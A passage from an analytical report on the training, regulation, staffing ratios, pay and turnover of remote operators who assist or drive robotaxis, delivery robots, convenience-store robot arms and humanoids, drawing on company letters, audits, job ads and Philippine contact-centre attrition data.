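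Waymo, which recertifies its agents every six months, is the only one of the seven companies that gave a fixed interval for repeat training. Recertification shows that an agent can still do a task in training conditions, but not that the agent has done it recently in service. As of February 2026, Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder had not been used outside training, so the senior agents qualified to use it had experience with it only from practice sessions. For a function like that, the interval between sessions matters more than how long the agent has been in the job.

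### Learning to drive remotely

Remote drivers need both judgement and practice at controlling a car through a screen, and Vay's training reflects this. In the first phase, trainees take theory classes and have driving lessons on private ground. They get used to the delay and possible connection problems, practise special manoeuvres, and learn how the car brings itself to a safe stop. They move to public roads only after showing that they can control the system, and a safety driver stays in the car. In the next phase, they study the local area, including its busy stretches, difficult junctions and places with a weak mobile signal.

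*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* compared two ways of teaching remote drivers the local area in Las Vegas. Six drivers studied it in detail, one road section at a time, including worst cases, while eight others practised typical scenarios. The first group braked less often, less sharply and more consistently, but it was also more experienced. Drivers with more than 500 kilometres of remote driving covered about 77 per cent of the distance in that group and 9 per cent in the other. The researchers accept that this may explain part of the difference in braking. With so few drivers and such a large gap in experience, the comparison is weak evidence for either method.

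The researchers also suggest using measured driving data to decide when someone is ready to drive without a safety driver on board. That would improve on the training at other companies described in *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?* by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues. The study used questionnaires from 16 working remote drivers at five companies and interviews with four people at three companies. It found that there was no standard training and that companies did not share their procedures. Most training relied on drivers' own estimates of their ability, which are a poor basis for letting someone drive alone because, as Kahneman and Klein found, confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

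One driver in the Oxford study needed six to eight weeks of training to feel completely comfortable, and another thought full adjustment took up to six months. Motional's 60 days of training are close to the lower figure, although its agents learn to advise a car rather than steer it. The Oxford drivers wanted training to include evasive manoeuvres and reaction tests, with a safety driver in the car, and to prepare people for pressure. Hardin and colleagues found that psychological training was largely missing, as was psychological screening to exclude people the job might harm.

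The interviewees also thought that even experts must drive every day to keep the skill. Four interviews are too few to establish how fast it fades, but the interviewees do this work, so their view deserves weight. If they are right, a remote driver returning from three months of leave or office work needs more than a valid certificate before taking a car onto a public road.

### The audit of Waymo

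In November 2025, Waymo (2025) reported TÜV SÜD's audit of its remote assistance and a separate audit of its safety case, the structured argument a company uses to justify putting driverless cars on public roads. The two audits took several months. The remote assistance auditors examined how Waymo trains its agents and puts its procedures into practice, and they watched training and daily operations during a site visit. They also reviewed cybersecurity and checked whether the agents were assisting the cars rather than driving them remotely.

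TÜV SÜD found that Waymo was following the AVSC's 2023 best practice for remote assistance. That document includes advice on training assistants and on how they should respond to a vehicle's request for help, according to Aurora, a consortium member that says it "led the charge" for clear definitions of the work. TÜV SÜD was an independent auditor, but it applied a standard that the industry had written for itself. The audit still has some value, because several days of observation might have exposed a company that skipped its own certification tests or let unqualified staff answer requests. None of the other six companies told Markey of a similar audit.

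In its announcement, Waymo published the auditors' conclusion but not their report. It gave no scores and did not say how long the course lasts, how many trainees fail, how many agents the auditors observed, or how often qualified agents give wrong answers.

### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for testing and deploying driverless vehicles. Its 2018 rules required companies to certify that each remote operator had completed training, according to Traffic Technology Today's *California DMV approves new rules for testing AVs without human drivers*. Zoox was referring to these rules when it assured Markey on 3 March 2026 that it met the state's training requirements. The DMV announced their replacement on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some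 of the new provisions took effect immediately and others later.

California's regulations now treat remote drivers separately from remote assistants, with stricter licence and permit rules for drivers. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its draft definitions of the two roles to match those of SAE International, the engineering body that defines the industry's levels of automation. Companies had objected that the draft did not fit industry standards. If Tesla used its 10-mile-per-hour function on a driverless car in California, the operator would presumably count as a remote driver. An assistant who tells a car that a light is green probably would not, although Koopman would call that driving.

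The California DMV's article on testing sets almost the same training rules for both groups. A separate article covers commercial deployment. A company must train and assess each operator on the automated driving system, the tools and the procedures for escalating a problem. It must then add the training needed for each kind of task, and may assign a task only to someone certified for it. It must also keep a current list of who is certified for what, and send the department a revised course outline within ten business days of any material change. Waymo was already certifying operators this way, by request type, when it described its system in February.

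These sections set no minimum number of training hours or supervised cases and no interval for refresher training. They also do not require recent practice. An assistant who passed a test on blocked roads in 2026 and then saw none for three years could still handle a blocked-road request in 2029, provided the company had left the certificate in force and the assistant's driving licence was still valid.

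The DMV is more specific about the test drivers who sit in the vehicles, as the table shows.

| Role in California's testing rules | Driving licence | What the training must include | Individual state permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver in the vehicle | Held for three years, with limits on violations and crashes | Instruction behind the wheel from an experienced driver; practice in recovering from hazardous situations | Yes |
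| Remote driver | Held for three years, with the same limits | The driving system, escalation, the tools and each assigned task | Yes |
| Remote assistant | Any valid licence | The driving system, escalation, the tools and each assigned type of request | None in the section on assistants |

A test driver must have practised recovering from hazardous driving situations, but the rules contain no similar requirement for a remote driver, who has less information and sees a delayed picture. The department also requires a minimum amount of experience for the software. Before a company can test vehicles with no one in the driver's seat, it must have driven 50,000 autonomous miles with test drivers on board for ordinary cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The only length of experience the department requires of a remote driver is three years with an ordinary licence, and it requires none of an assistant.

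The department has a reasonable case for not setting a minimum number of hours. Hours are a poor measure of practice, companies' tools differ, and a demanding test for each task could screen out people who would get through a fixed course. But the company designs and marks the test while also needing to fill the jobs, and the rules require it to send the state a course outline but not its pass marks. A minimum number of supervised cases for each type of request would better fit rules that already work task by task.

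The rules require remote drivers and assistants to be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop in its path, and follow instructions from police and fire crews. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying to test driverless cars has also had to certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds. Staff who take these calls now need training in talking to emergency responders as well as in working at a screen.

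Enforcement has become more flexible too. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for legislators, explains that under the 2018 rules the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now cut the size of a fleet, its hours or its area. In principle, if the DMV finds that a company's operators are badly trained, it can shrink the service until the training improves. The paper also covers one of the disputes about Waymo's overseas staff. The DMV confirmed to the committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so the state's licence rule does not stop operators from working abroad.

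At the federal level, Zoox operates under an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that expressly allows its remote assistance and includes training and reporting requirements, which Zoox did not describe. For driverless trucks, any federal training requirement for remote assistants would depend on the passage of the BUILD America 250 Act or a successor.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

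Germany has rules specifically for remote driving. Its transport ministry issued them on 16 July 2025 in an ordinance published in the *Bundesgesetzblatt* (2025) as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*. The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. According to the notes to an earlier draft, available in English from the European Commission, a separate ordinance was needed because Germany's existing rules for autonomous vehicles assumed that software does the driving, whereas in remote driving a person does. The notes also give the example of an autonomous vehicle reaching the edge of its operating area, where a remote driver could take over.

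According to *Germany*, by another law firm, Bird & Bird, the ordinance requires remote drivers to be at least 21, to have held a licence for the relevant class of vehicle for at least three years, and to complete special training in remote control. They must also meet the standards of personal suitability that apply to passenger transport. Germany therefore sets a minimum of experience, but ordinary driving counts towards it, so the special training has to prepare people who may never have driven remotely.

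Remote drivers must be employees of the vehicle's keeper, the person or company responsible for running it, so a company could not hand remote driving to a vendor as Waymo does with assistance in the Philippines. This makes it clear who is responsible for training. Under the ministry's draft, the keeper had to ensure and document that its drivers met the requirements, including successful completion of the training, according to Noerr's *Draft of a Remote-Controlled Vehicles Regulation*. A vendor's staff, by contrast, might qualify under one company's course and then drive for another whose cars handle differently.

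In 2023, the United Kingdom's Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, found no express legal requirement for a driver to be inside the vehicle. Hardin and colleagues report that the commission recommended specific training in the difficulties of remote driving, along with regular health checks and frequent breaks. It also suggested that remote drivers work only in the country where their vehicle is. These recommendations did not bind companies.

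Companies can also use BSI Flex 1887, a British standard for remote operators. Under the standard, remote drivers should know the vehicle's states and the specific conditions they will drive in, and should train in realistic surroundings, according to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*. The Vay researchers noted a lack of comprehensive research on whether such training works in real traffic, since most earlier studies had put untrained people in simulators or on closed courses. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has also called for studies of how best to train remote operators.

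## How do delivery-robot and humanoid firms hire and train their operators?

Senator Markey's inquiry covered companies that run cars and trucks, so it produced no comparable information about the people who operate delivery robots, shop robots and humanoids. Most of the evidence on them comes from job advertisements, one annual report, a few press articles and remarks by executives. Advertisements show what a firm asks for, but the people it hires can be quite different. There is also little research. *Navigating the Last Mile*, an interview study with people in the delivery-robot industry, begins by noting that little is known about the real experience of operating these machines.

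### Delivery robots: watching, helping and driving

A pavement delivery robot is a lidded box on wheels that carries a meal or a bag of groceries to a customer nearby. The firms ask less of applicants than robotaxi companies do, possibly because the robots are lighter and slower than cars, so an operator's mistake is less likely to kill someone.

Starship Technologies had more than 2,700 delivery robots in May 2026, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 158* (2026), and has a control centre in Tallinn, Estonia. In its advertisement for that centre, *Robot Operator* (2023), the firm asked for good reactions and motor skills, attention to detail and good English. Applicants had to be willing to work shifts and to stay alert in front of a screen for several hours at a time. They needed to be fluent with computers but did not need technical skills, and Starship did not list a driving licence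 as a requirement.

The job combined driving, assisting and supervising. Operators watched the robots, took control in certain traffic situations and talked to the handlers on the pavement. They also logged faults, dealt with problems during tests and mapped routes. Someone who has mapped a route and watched a test go wrong probably understands the robots better than someone who only answers their requests for help. In an advertisement online in July 2024, Starship Technologies used a new title, *Remote Assistance Specialist*, for what looks like much the same job in Tallinn.

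In 2023 Starship described its robots as "99% autonomous", with people making the difficult decisions. In a later advertisement it said only that it was "striving" for 99%. Starship didn't explain what the percentage measured. If it meant the share of road crossings made without help, operators would have been getting more than 1,400 calls a day by mid-2025, when the robots were making more than 140,000 crossings a day. If it meant distance or time, the number of calls could be far higher or lower.

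The figure for crossings comes from Starship Technologies' *Director of Global Remote Operations*, a job advertisement for a manager of about 200 people in three teams. The teams handle customer and merchant support, remote robot assistance, and system monitoring. Some of the staff work for Starship and others for outside contractors. Starship wanted a manager from a high-volume operation such as banking or telecommunications, which suggests it sees the department as something like a call centre. Starship did not give the size of the remote assistance team.

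Coco, whose robots deliver in Los Angeles and Chicago, started closer to pure remote driving. In an undated advertisement, *Robot Pilot*, the company invited people to accept delivery jobs and drive the robots from a "virtual robot cockpit" after "a brief training". Driving a pavement robot takes less preparation than driving one of Vay's cars, but a pilot still has to steer it across streets with traffic. The "brief" training could mean an hour or a week.

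Since then, Coco's software has taken over more of the driving. In 2024 Coco described assigning more robots to each pilot as the way to grow cheaply. By April 2025, pilots watched the camera feeds and took control in places such as busy intersections and construction zones, according to *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025). In February 2026 Semafor's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* described a fully autonomous model that can use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 miles per hour, while human workers help track congestion.

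These changes make it harder to learn the job. A pilot who drove whole deliveries got hours of easy practice on empty pavements before meeting a bad junction. A recruit who takes control only at the bad junctions meets them without that practice, and perhaps at twice the speed. Coco may have lengthened its training to compensate, but it has not published a newer description of the training.

Early on, Kiwibot, known for its campus delivery robots, relied on operators in Medellín, Colombia, who watched the robots and helped them across streets, according to WFH.team, a website about remote jobs. The site also reports that the company has since made its robots more autonomous and renamed itself Robot.com in May 2025. The only wage it has advertised in the United States is for a different job. Kiwibot's ad, *Robot Operations Technician*, offered a part-time contractor in San Francisco $20 to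 $25 an hour to work beside the robots, teach them tasks and record data.

Some delivery-robot operators work alongside the robots rather than remotely. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study, found operators discreetly following robots that the public thought were autonomous. They drove the robots by hand to their waiting places in the morning, monitored them on site, photographed their dashboards after deliveries and took them back to charge at five o'clock. The study calls this "staged autonomy". Following a robot on foot has a training advantage over working in a control centre, because the operator sees the kerb that stopped the robot and what happened next.

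### How many robots for each operator

The number of robots per operator determines how much attention each robot gets and how often an operator practises. Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 delivery robots at the end of 2025. According to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for that year, remote supervisors watch the fleet through video links and help at crossings or when a robot cannot get past something. If a robot has broken down or has too little charge to return, a team member nearby fetches it. One supervisor can look after several deliveries at once, but Serve does not say how many in its description of its business.

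SupplyChainBrain, in an undated summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Serve had one supervisor for every four robots and hoped to raise that to hundreds of robots per supervisor. *CostNav* (2025), a research benchmark on the economics of delivery robots, reproduces an estimate from an earlier Serve filing that the company's robots could navigate over 80 per cent of their environment by themselves. If the other 20 per cent means that each robot needs help for a fifth of its time, four robots would keep one person busy for 80 per cent of a shift, which would help explain the ratio. With the same workload, one person could look after 100 robots only if each needed help less than one per cent of the time.

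Each Serve supervisor probably now oversees more than four robots. At the end of 2025 Serve employed 380 people, about 186 of them (49 per cent) in operations, including all depot staff. Jaimin (2026), in the blog post *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, cites Serve's figure of 812 robots delivering on an average day. If all 812 were out at once, a ratio of one supervisor to four robots would require 203 supervisors, more than Serve's whole operations staff. In that case, either each supervisor now oversees more robots or Serve uses people it does not employ.

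Jaimin also cites unnamed researchers who interviewed people in the industry and found about three robots per operator at a typical company and perhaps seven at the most advanced. Starship's ratio must be much higher. Even if all 200 people in its remote department helped robots, only about 80 would be on duty at a time, or one for every 33 robots in the fleet, assuming a 40-hour week and a 14-hour service day. The staff and fleet figures are almost a year apart, but no reasonable adjustment for that or for the service hours would bring the ratio down to three.

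The two ratios probably describe different jobs. An operator with three robots can supervise them all, while one with 33 mostly answers requests, as Waymo's agents do.

In an interview quoted in *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, executives at Coco gave the example of one person watching ten robots when one of them stalls. If that adds five minutes to all the other orders, they said, the service is "not usable". Hot food puts operators under time pressure, and they may learn to choose whatever gets a robot moving soonest. Sacra also repeats Coco's own figure of under 300 milliseconds to hand a robot over to an operator, but that covers only the connection. Working out what is going on can take the operator far longer.

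Serve designs its robots to override a supervisor's command and stop if the command risks a collision, which gives some protection against hurried decisions. These stops could also help supervisors learn by giving them immediate feedback on bad commands, unless they come to treat the stops as routine. Serve limits supervisors' help to "specific, predefined situations" and calls them "highly trained", but does not state how long their training takes.

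### Shop robots in Tokyo, operators in Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robot arms that restock convenience-store drinks shelves from behind. The FamilyMart chain signed up in 2022 for a monthly fee that covered the arm, maintenance, and remote workers who could take control through a virtual-reality headset, according to The Star's *Robot arms are replacing shelf stockers in Japan’s stores* (2022).

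Astro Robotics, a company in Manila, employs remote operators for robot arms in Japanese convenience stores. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) reported that it had more than 30 staff and was still in a pilot phase. By October 2025 it had about 60 staff, and the arms were in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores in Tokyo, according to the opening of a Rest of World report reprinted in Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. The staff monitor the arms around the clock. When an arm drops a can, an operator puts on a headset and uses joysticks to pick it up.

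Waymo's agents in the Philippines can only advise a car, whereas Astro's operators move the robot themselves. The video delay between Manila and Tokyo matters less to Astro's operators than it would to a remote driver, because a can that has fallen stays where it is and they can work slowly.

According to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which retells the Rest of World report, one operator supervises up to 50 robots and intervenes about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time. It also reports that the robots work without help 96 per cent of the time. These figures cannot all describe a normal shift, because 50 robots that each needed help 4 per cent of the time would need 16 hours of help from one operator, while 50 interventions of five minutes would take just over four hours. The 4 per cent may be a share of attempts rather than of time.

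Fifty robots per operator also looks like a maximum. If 60 people each work 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any moment. With one arm per shop, each of them would cover 21 arms. Telexistence said in 2022 that its robots needed no help 98 per cent of the time, but the two percentages may measure different things, so they are not evidence that the robots got worse.

The number of interventions is the most useful of these figures. An operator who handles 50 in a shift and works 220 shifts a year handles 11,000 a year, far more than most remote assistants for cars can expect if their software keeps improving. Feedback is also quick, because the operator can see whether the can is standing on the shelf. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, this is a good job for learning a skill. The cases vary less than on a street, but more than the task suggests. In a statement about its work with the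 AI company Physical Intelligence, Telexistence said that some errors are unpredictable and have many possible ways to recover from them, such as when drinks roll over inside the display shelves.

Astro's operators earn $250 to $315 a month, about the same as a call-centre agent, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, another retelling of the Rest of World report. At 40 hours a week, that is about $1.45 to $1.80 an hour. Juan Paolo Villonco, Astro's founder, attributed the arrangement to the difficulty and cost of hiring shelf stackers in Japan. A quick and accurate operator could earn about as much answering phones, without having to wear a robot-control headset.

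The headset is probably the hardest physical part of the job. Rowel Atienza, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that repeatedly putting one on can be exhausting, and compared it to teleportation. The operator's surroundings vanish and the floor seems to change level, which can cause accidents. With 50 interventions a shift, an operator would put the headset on every ten minutes on average. Outsource Accelerator lists cybersickness, the nausea and disorientation that virtual reality can cause, among the risks of the work. Neither source gives the number of Astro's staff who suffer from it.

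Manila Bulletin reported in 2023 that Astro trains its staff to develop virtual-reality software and use augmented reality. Villonco hoped that staff would move up into technical support, engineering and robotics research. This training could help operators understand why a robot arm fails, but the article did not give the course length or mention a test. Villonco was also promoting a young company, so these plans are weak evidence of what happened in practice.

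The number of operators may soon grow. In November 2026 FamilyMart announced that it would install the drinks robots in all its Japanese shops from 2027 (Master Blaster, 2026, *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, SoraNews24). At the 2025 rate of one employee for every five shops, the chain's roughly 16,000 shops would need about 3,200 operators. Astro or another contractor would have to hire and train them very quickly, and newcomers would then outnumber people with a year's practice. If better software removed most of the calls for help instead, fewer operators would be needed, but each would get fewer chances to practise on each arm.

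### What the firms disclose

The table brings together the staffing details for these companies, with the date of each figure where there is one.

| Company | Where operators work | What they do | Robots per operator | Pay | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | Tallinn (2023); other sites not given | Watch robots, help them and sometimes drive (2023) | Not given; at least 30 by the estimate above | Not given | Not given |
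| Serve | Not given; the company has staff in the US and Canada (2025) | Watch and assist at crossings and obstacles (2025) | Four (undated) | Not given | "Highly trained"; length not given |
| Coco | Not given | Drive (undated); take over at difficult spots (2025) | Not given | Not given | "Brief" (undated) |
| Kiwibot | Medellín in its early years | Watch and assist, mainly at crossings | Not given | Not given for operators | Not given |
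| Telexistence, through Astro Robotics | Manila | Watch robots and control them by headset | Up to 50 (2025) | $250 to $315 a month (2025) | Virtual- and augmented-reality skills; length not given (2023) |

### Recording data for robots with hands

Telexistence also uses its operators to produce training data. It records their interventions, and under its partnership with Physical Intelligence those recordings help train models that should eventually do the recoveries without a person. The companies describe a loop in which they add new operating data, retrain the model and redeploy it in the shops. Operators who stand up fallen cans are therefore helping to automate that task, presumably starting with its most common forms.

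Telexistence also sells demonstration work. In January 2026 it was due to open a "Motion Data Factory", which records robot movements for other robot makers and universities. Customers pay by hours recorded and task difficulty. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and a supplier to the industry, describes Telexistence's operators driving a robot through real shop tasks, such as checking out a bottle of drink at the till, to train models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. There is no public information on whether the people in Manila who take over the drinks arms when they fail also make these recordings.

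Humanoid robots need the same two kinds of help. At IO-AI Tech, a start-up north of central Shenzhen, workers wear headsets and motion-tracking gear and hold controllers to make humanoids do factory and convenience-store jobs, according to University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, which reprints the start of a reporter's account. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the Chinese company AgiBot ran a site in Shanghai for 17 hours a day, where operators guided dozens of humanoids through repeatedly folding T-shirts and making sandwiches. Running for 17 hours takes at least two shifts of operators, so a robot there could collect data for twice as long as any one worker.

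Among American makers, Tesla advertised in 2024 for data collectors who could walk for more than seven hours a day in a motion-capture suit and a headset, which called for stamina rather than the attention Starship had asked for. Figure announced in 2025 that it would collect video of people moving around in homes, which requires neither a robot nor a teleoperator. If that approach works well enough, demonstration work could shrink before many people have made a career of it.

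Some companies plan to sell humanoids that cannot yet work alone and have people control them remotely when needed. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot, Neo, in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could use a headset to control the robot for chores it had not learned, at times the owner agreed to. Foundation, which makes humanoids for factories, wants people to step in only in rare cases, according to Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy*. It reasons that a robot that needs constant control for three shifts a day needs three operators and so saves no labour. Foundation's first customer is a car manufacturer, where a stalled robot can hold up the work before and after it on the line, so an operator would have to solve an unfamiliar problem while the rest of the line waits.

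### A day of demonstrations and a day of interventions

Firms do not publish their operators' schedules, so this shift is an illustration with invented numbers. A worker puts on the headset and checks that the robot's hands follow their own. The day's task is to pick up a bottle, scan it and place it in a bag, which takes the worker 40 seconds. A colleague then takes the bottle out, sets it down a few centimetres to the left, marks the recording as good and starts the next one. At 90 seconds a cycle, they make 40 recordings an hour, or 240 in six hours. In mid-afternoon they change to a larger bottle, which slips a few times, and the colleague discards those recordings.

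On this schedule the worker repeats one movement 240 times and sees the result immediately each time, which is close to ideal practice. By the end of the week, the worker will be much better at judging depth from a flat or stereoscopic picture, and will have learned to allow for the delay and to close the gripper gently without feeling the bottle. They will also know how far the arm reaches and which grips fail. These control skills would help anyone who later had to free a stuck robot.

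An intervention shift in Manila is less regular. The operator monitors a set of shops, and an arm stops every ten minutes or so. The operator has to find out what happened, choose a remedy, put on the headset, carry out the remedy, return control to the software and resume monitoring. Controlling the arm by hand may take less than a minute, and it is the only part of this work that a day of demonstrations prepares the operator for.

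Suppose an arm stops with a can lying on its side in front of it. A good demonstration worker could stand the can up at the first attempt, but the arm will probably knock over the next one too unless someone deals with the cause. A shop employee may have loaded the shelf behind the arm incorrectly. Master Blaster quotes a commenter who said they had worked with the robot and had to put a set number of items in specific spots. Condensation on a camera could have shifted the software's estimate of where the shelf is, or engineers may have released an update that morning that makes the gripper close too early. The fallen can looks the same in each case.

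An operator has to look beyond the can to tell these causes apart. If arms in six other shops started dropping cans after the update, the software is the likely cause, and the right response is to alert the engineers. If only one shop has the problem and it began just after a delivery, a phone call to the shop might be enough. The same commenter complained that the robot often went wrong and that each time they had to use an iPad or call someone. One anonymous comment is weak evidence of how often the arms fail, but some failures clearly need someone in the shop to fix them, and the operator has to recognise those.

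Demonstration work leaves this out because of how firms set it up. The worker controls every movement, so there is no software decision to explain. A colleague prepares the scene and clears up after a failed attempt. The worker also doesn't hand control back to the software at the end. In work that does involve a handover, an operator who stands a fallen can up five centimetres from where the software expects it may fix the problem on the screen but cause another when the software resumes.

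The first section called this kind of diagnosis system knowledge, and it goes out of date faster than control skill. Standing up a can by joystick will feel much the same next year. But every time Telexistence retrains its models and returns them to the shops, the software may stop making some errors and start making others. An operator who has learned that a certain pause means a misread label has to notice when that is no longer true, or have an engineer explain the change.

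The Kiwibot technician's job offers the best preparation of any in the advertisements. Kiwibot wanted one person to work on site, in close contact with its robotics team, running a robot through the day, helping it learn new routines, recording the data and quickly spotting bugs. That person would see a robot fail, could ask the engineers why, and would be there when they tried a fix. An operator who works for a contractor in another country is much less likely to learn why a robot failed, even after 11,000 interventions.

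A firm that does both kinds of work could narrow this gap without moving anyone. It could show demonstration workers recordings of robots that failed while running autonomously, pause each one a few seconds before the error, and ask them to predict what will go wrong and why. The workers could then check their answers against the engineers' findings. Telexistence must have thousands of suitable recordings from its shops, and spending an hour a day on them would mean about 40 fewer bottles restocked.

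## How long do remote operators stay?

Operators probably need months to learn to tell a faulty software update from a badly loaded shelf, and the company loses that knowledge when they leave. Outsiders do not know how often operators leave. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey gave a turnover rate or an average tenure. His office's 14 questions covered licences, sobriety, training, shifts and fatigue, but not turnover or tenure. Waymo came closest, describing its Event Response Team as its "most senior and experienced" assistants, but it did not give a number of years.

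Operators themselves have said little in public. In a footnote to the letter, Markey's office cites a former Waymo operator who spoke to Reuters anonymously in 2021. The footnote covers how often he had to intervene, but not how long he worked there or why he left. Hardin and colleagues surveyed only remote drivers who were still working, so their results exclude people who had left the job. The number of drivers in Vay's published data falls, but a driver can drop out of a data set without leaving the company.

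Job advertisements are also weak evidence of how long operators stay. Astro Robotics advertised its operator job in Manila as full-time, which describes the weekly hours rather than the length of the contract. Coco invited its pilots to "accept" delivery jobs. A pilot who works that way can stop accepting them, so even Coco might struggle to tell when that pilot has left.

### Upper limits on tenure

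Operators cannot have worked in a service for longer than it has existed, and for young services this limit is firmer evidence than anything in the advertisements. Tesla wrote to Markey on 26 March 2026 that its driverless service in Austin had been running since June 2025. Its operators could then have had at most about nine months' experience of helping driverless cars in that service, though some may have practised on test cars earlier. By December 2026 the limit had risen to 18 months.

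Telexistence has had robots in Tokyo convenience stores since 2022, according to Human Progress. Astro, which supplies the operators in Manila, had more than 30 staff in 2023 and about 60 in October 2025. Even if nobody left in between, 20 to 30 of the 60 had joined since the first count, and the number would be higher if Astro replaced people who left.

A former Waymo operator spoke to Reuters in 2021, so some of the company's current operators could have more than five years' experience. Waymo has not said how many do, or when its centres in the Philippines opened.

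Time with the company can also differ from time in the job. Aurora retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistance specialists, and one of them might have six years at Aurora but only three months in remote assistance. A company could therefore accurately report a long average tenure for a team that is mostly new to the job.

### Turnover in Philippine contact centres

Among jobs with measured turnover, contact-centre work in the Philippines is probably the closest to remote robot operation. About half of Waymo's agents work there, through vendors. Like call-centre staff, they take short tasks from a shared queue, and managers time and score their work. Astro pays its operators about what a call-centre agent earns. The comparison is much weaker for Aurora's employees in Texas and Vay's drivers in Las Vegas.

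The consulting firm Willis Towers Watson surveyed turnover each year for the Contact Center Association of the Philippines, which had 145 members. Newsbytes.PH's *Attrition rates in PH contact center firms continue to go down* gives the fullest breakdown of the results. In 2022, 31 per cent of staff left voluntarily and 14.1 per cent involuntarily, a total of 45 per cent. The survey also found that 9.9 per cent of agents had abandoned their jobs by staying away without leave. The total must already include them, because it is the sum of the voluntary and involuntary figures.

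Turnover among contact center agents used to be higher. Philippine Star's *Contact centers post slowing attrition rate* (2024) reported that 60 to 70 per cent left each year until 2016, when the rate began to fall below 50 per cent. Voluntary departures alone were 36 per cent in 2021.

The decline in turnover after 2022 is less certain than the headlines suggest. Preliminary turnover for the first half of 2023 was 28 per cent, including 19 per cent who left voluntarily. The association expected a voluntary rate of 25 to 30 per cent for the whole year, so only another 6 to 11 per cent would have had to leave voluntarily in the second half. If the second half had matched the first, voluntary departures would have reached 38 per cent and total turnover about 56 per cent, both higher than in 2022. The 2022 figure of 45 per cent is therefore the better one to use, although it is now four years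 old.

| Group and period | What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine contact centres, until 2016 | Agents leaving their company in a year | 60–70% | Philippine Star |
| The same, 2021 | Voluntary departures in a year | 36% | Philippine Star |
| The same, 2022 | Voluntary and involuntary departures in a year | 45% | Newsbytes.PH |
| The same, first half of 2023 | Voluntary and involuntary departures in six months | 28% | Newsbytes.PH |
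| All industries in Metro Manila, first quarter of 2019 | Resignations and layoffs in three months | 8.8% | Philippine Statistics Authority |

The last row needs care because the Philippine Statistics Authority defines its "labor turnover rate" as the rate of hiring minus the rate of leaving. The rate was 0.5 per cent in that quarter and cannot be compared with the contact centres' 45 per cent. The comparable figure is the separation rate, which was 8.8 per cent in the quarter, or about 35 per cent a year if the other quarters were similar. Contact centres lost staff faster than the average Manila employer, but perhaps by only ten percentage points, and the two figures come from different years.

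If Waymo's vendors lost 45 per cent of their estimated 150 agents each year, they would have to replace about 68 a year, or more than one a week.

### Would operators leave faster or slower?

Contact-centre agents in the survey could evidently give more than one reason for resigning. The most common were better pay (69 per cent), better opportunities for growth (68 per cent) and health (46 per cent).

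Astro's pay gives its operators no particular reason to stay. Waymo's vendors may pay more, because they require a clean driving record, good English and a pass in each certification test. Waymo did not disclose wages in its letter, however. In the United States, the clearest incentive to stay is Aurora's offer of bonuses and shares. Eligible operators who expect the company to grow may stay despite dull 12-hour shifts.

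The chance of promotion to the Event Response Team, which does harder and more varied work, could keep Waymo's American agents from leaving. The team's existence shows that at least some agents have stayed long enough for Waymo to consider them senior. Agents in the Philippines cannot join it. They can presumably become supervisors with the vendor, but a site needs few supervisors. Since growth mattered to departing call-centre agents almost as much as pay, these limited prospects may lead ambitious agents in the Philippines to leave sooner. Promotions also take experienced agents off the ordinary queue without counting as turnover.

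Some of the health problems may come from night work, which operators cannot entirely avoid. If Waymo uses its centres on both sides of the Pacific to give most agents daytime hours, those agents have an advantage over call-centre staff in Manila who answer American customers at 3 a.m. Astro cannot do the same because Tokyo is only one hour ahead of Manila, so somebody in Manila has to work through the night.

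There is little evidence on monotony and mental strain. Waymo runs a "Wellness & Resilience" programme that checks agents for cognitive overload and poor mental health, so it presumably regards these as risks of the job. It published no results from these checks. The robot job is probably better than call-centre work in one respect, because an ordinary Waymo agent mostly answers questions from software, while a call-centre agent may spend the day with angry customers.

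The contact-centre association credited the industry's falling turnover to home working and to new offices in the provinces, closer to where staff live. Remote operators are unlikely to be allowed to work from home. Waymo controls entry to its centres by badge, and Aurora and May Mobility also keep their operators in dedicated rooms. These rules are sensible for people who advise vehicles, but they remove a benefit many agents value. In the survey, 78 per cent preferred a mix of home and office. However, the explanation for the falling turnover comes from the industry itself, and Philippine Star also reported that 47 per cent of agents preferred working on site, against 41 per cent who preferred working remotely.

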